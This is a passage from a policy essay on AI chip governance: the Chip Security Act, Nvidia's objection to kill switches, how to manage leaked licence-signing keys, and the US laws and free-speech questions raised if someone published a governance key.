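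The bill closest to passing, the Chip Security Act, would help officials find diverted chips but would not require a way to switch them off. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a non-lawyer, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as "periodic on-site audits". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chips. Only the signals would need a secret key in each chip, so Commerce could carry out the law without creating any governance keys.

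By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two other bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, but Congress had not yet released the final text, and the act was not yet law.

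The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits.

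### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a reply, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that built-in controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia preferred optional software that customers know about and control.

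Reber's main precedent was the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials a way to decrypt messages. The comparison is only partly apt, because an operating licence does not give anyone access to the owner's data, while Clipper was designed to do so. But Clipper also failed as a control, because in 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep its encryption and escape government access.

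CNAS had answered much of this objection in 2024, arguing that chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, because a licence could work openly and attestation could prove compliance without revealing private data. Petrie and Aarne wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the whole design for the same reason. Supporters of the Chip Security Act also point out that it deals with location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that chips already transmit a lot of data about their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. Critics at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy replied in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that even location checks could make the chips less secure.

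Making the system open addresses the concern about a secret backdoor, but not the objection that it has a single point of failure, since it still depends on a secret key. In Petrie's design, a thief with the licence-signing key could issue licences but could not cancel anyone else's, so the theft would weaken export controls without shutting down hospitals or data centres. A thief with the firmware-signing key could do much more harm, but Nvidia already has such a key and has to protect it whether or not Congress passes a new law. Reber's objection is stronger against the licensing service. If an attack or a political dispute prevented the service from issuing licences, chips would stop working as their allowances ran out.

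### One leaked key or a million exposed chips

*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) distinguishes the keys that manufacturers install in devices from the private keys that they keep. The difference matters when a key leaks. If one chip's private key leaks, another device could pose as that chip and report a false location. The regulator can stop accepting reports signed with that key and investigate the chip's owner, while every other chip's reports stay reliable. But if a regulator's licence-signing key leaks, every chip that accepts its signature is at risk.

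Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware they had physical access to, so a regulator should expect attackers to extract the keys from some chips. An issuer's key is easier to guard because it never has to leave the issuer's premises, but it is far more valuable to a thief.

Whether an issuer's key can be replaced depends on where the chips store the matching public key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest memory that nobody can modify, which stops an owner from substituting another key but also stops the regulator from replacing a compromised one. Petrie puts the public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with a signed update and block the old version. This works only if the manufacturer's own signing key is safe and the owner installs the update.

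The following example uses imaginary figures. A million chips need licences, and after a leak their owners move 70% of the affected chips to a new trusted key within 90 days:

- If all the chips share one key, the leak exposes 1,000,000 chips at first and 300,000 after 90 days.
- If every 10,000 chips have a separate key, there are 100 keys. A leak of one exposes 10,000 chips at first and 3,000 after 90 days.

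An honest owner has to update, because the regulator will sign new licences only with the new key. Someone with smuggled chips and counterfeit licences has good reason not to update, so the 30% of chips without the new key could include most of those the regulator cares about.

Separate keys limit the damage from one leak, but they do not necessarily reduce the average damage. Suppose there are a million chips, and each key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in a year, independently of the others. A single shared key would expose an average of 1,000 chips a year, and so would 100 keys that each covered 10,000 chips. But with 100 keys, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 0.1% to about 9.5%. The regulator would be accepting a higher chance of a manageable leak to avoid a small chance of a disastrous one. That is probably worthwhile, but only if the regulator stores the keys separately,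 since a thief who could take all 100 at once would expose the whole fleet.

As another protection, Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence. If a chip needs signatures from two of three regulators, and each regulator's key has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least two leak that year is about 0.03%. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also raises the possibility of approval by several parties, but it mainly proposes putting thousands of security blocks in each chip, each of which would check for authorisation. The blocks would make a physical attack harder. They would not help against a leaked issuer key if they all accepted the same key.

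### Which laws would reach a publisher

No American court appears to have ruled on the publication of a governance key, and Congress wrote the existing laws to protect other kinds of secrets. Section 1201 is a poor fit because computing power is not a copyrighted work, unlike the films that DeCSS unlocked.

Two appeals courts dealt with similar problems in 2004. In *Lexmark v. Static Control*, which EFF cited against TI, Lexmark had programmed its printers to reject any toner cartridge whose chip could not complete a secret exchange of numbers. Static Control sold chips that could. Lexmark argued that the exchange controlled access to the copyrighted program that ran the printer, but the Sixth Circuit noted that anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly from its memory, so the exchange controlled only whether the printer would work. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, Chamberlain,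 which made garage door openers, sued Skylink for selling a universal remote control. The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought, and the remote had no reasonable connection with copyright infringement.

An operating licence resembles Lexmark's exchange of numbers. A counterfeit licence would make a chip calculate, but it would not necessarily help anyone read or copy Nvidia's code. Nvidia would have a better claim if it encrypted the firmware and the same key decrypted it, or if the chip would not load other copyrighted software without a licence. In a 2010 case, the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nvidia's home state of California, held that circumvention need not be connected with infringement, but it rejected a claim about code that customers could already read on their own hard drives. A regulator would face a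 further difficulty because circumvention under section 1201 means acting without the copyright owner's authority, not the government's.

Trade secret law fits a manufacturer's signing key well, since the key is valuable only while secret. A regulator's key is harder to classify, because a trade secret must have economic value from being secret and a regulator has no competitors. Federal law also makes stealing a trade secret a crime, with up to 15 years in prison for someone who intends to benefit a foreign government. These laws would apply to an employee who stole the key and perhaps to the first person who knowingly published it. They would be much less useful against later publishers once the key was widely known, as in Bunner's case.

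The export rules leave most published technology and software uncontrolled. But they restrict the transfer of "access information", such as passwords and decryption keys, if the sender knows that the transfer will release controlled technology or software in unencrypted form without the required permission. A signing key does not decrypt anything, so it seems to fall outside this rule, though a key that decrypted secret firmware might not. The government would have a stronger case against someone who gave a key or counterfeit licences to a particular smuggler, because the export rules forbid helping others to violate them and knowingly servicing an illegally exported chip.

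The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Sony used against Hotz, forbids trafficking in "any password or similar information" that allows unauthorised access to a computer. Prosecutors must prove intent to defraud, which would be difficult against a researcher or protester who posted a key publicly. They would also have to explain why someone who runs their own chip in their own building lacks authorisation. The Act applies more naturally to someone who broke into the regulator's computers to get the key.

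If the government classified its key, prosecutors might use section 798 of the federal criminal code, which forbids publishing classified information about American codes and cryptographic systems. Courts have not tested whether that section covers a key for signing commercial chip licences. Congress could avoid these gaps by specifically banning the publication of governance keys, but a court would then have to decide whether the ban was constitutional.

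### Whether the key is protected speech

Under Newman's reasoning about DeCSS, a published governance key would probably count as speech, like the AACS key, and a ban on publishing it would probably be content-neutral. Keeping AI chips from hostile militaries is at least a substantial government interest, and in *TikTok v. Garland* the Supreme Court deferred heavily to the government's predictions about national security. A carefully written ban would therefore have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, someone who posted the key without comment might not even qualify for that scrutiny.

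The publisher could argue that the key is evidence that the control has failed, much as Corley said his readers expected to see DeCSS. That argument is weaker for a signing key than for DeCSS. Anyone who has the key can prove it by signing a harmless sentence, and readers can check the signature with the public key without learning the secret. So a newspaper could show that a regulator had lost control of its key without printing it. A ban on printing the key that still allowed this would suppress much less public debate than one that also covered descriptions of the leak.

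The key might still have lawful uses, such as letting a researcher test alternative firmware on licensed chips, so Volokh's exception for information with almost no lawful use would not clearly apply. His exception for extraordinarily serious harm would depend on what the extra chips made possible, and a judge should ask for evidence of that. *Bartnicki* would help a journalist who received the key lawfully and could show that the public needed to see it, but the possibility of a signed proof makes that need harder to show.

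An order issued before publication would be a prior restraint, but the government could give a better reason for it than the film studios had. In the example above, a 90-day delay would let owners protect 700,000 chips. A judge could limit the order to the time needed for replacement and require the regulator to show progress. Birss could not easily have done this with the Megamos cipher, because it was fixed in millions of car keys. Once the signing key was widely available, the order would lose most of this justification.

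### How chips differ from discs

Revoking keys is easier for AI chips than it was for films. Anyone with a computer and a DVD drive could use DeCSS, but a governance key is useless to someone without AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer training on more than 100,000 H100s. Companies operating on that scale depend on manufacturers for repairs and more chips, and a regulator can fine them. Their engineers can also update thousands of chips at once, whereas AACS LA had to wait for millions of people to update their players.

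If a governance key for AI chips were published, one smuggler with 10,000 chips could do far more harm with it than a thousand hobbyists, who might do none. Removing most of the copies from the web would achieve little if the smuggler had already saved one. Legal action would work better against a company that sold devices or services for running chips on counterfeit licences, as Intel found with hardware makers after the HDCP leak, provided that the company did business somewhere a court could reach.

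Foreign governments are the hardest users to deter. An American injunction would not bind China's military, and a state that obtained a key would have good reason to keep it secret, as SlySoft did with its reserve of AACS keys. The state could then use the key for years, and there would be no publisher to sue. If a key leaked publicly, the regulator would at least know to replace it, so publication could sometimes do less damage than secret use.

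Regulators can send inspectors to a large data centre, which needs a building and a great deal of electricity and cooling, whereas film studios could not search homes for copied films. In Petrie's design, the chip records the number of the last licence it used. If that number were higher than any the regulator had issued, an inspector would know that something was wrong, provided the chip's record was reliable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify limits on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rehman warned, however, that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move the evidence first. Inspections also work only at sites that regulators know about and may enter, and smugglers and hostile states will try to hide their sites or keep inspectors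 out.

Partial success is also worth more with chips than with films, because one unlocked film can be copied across the internet, while a key that unlocks one chip does not create another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore presents firmware controls as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. Chips become obsolete faster than film collections. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears, so even a key that nobody could replace would lose much of its value within a few years. But the owner of a model trained on unlicensed chips during that time can still copy the model file to other machines after the regulator has revoked the key.
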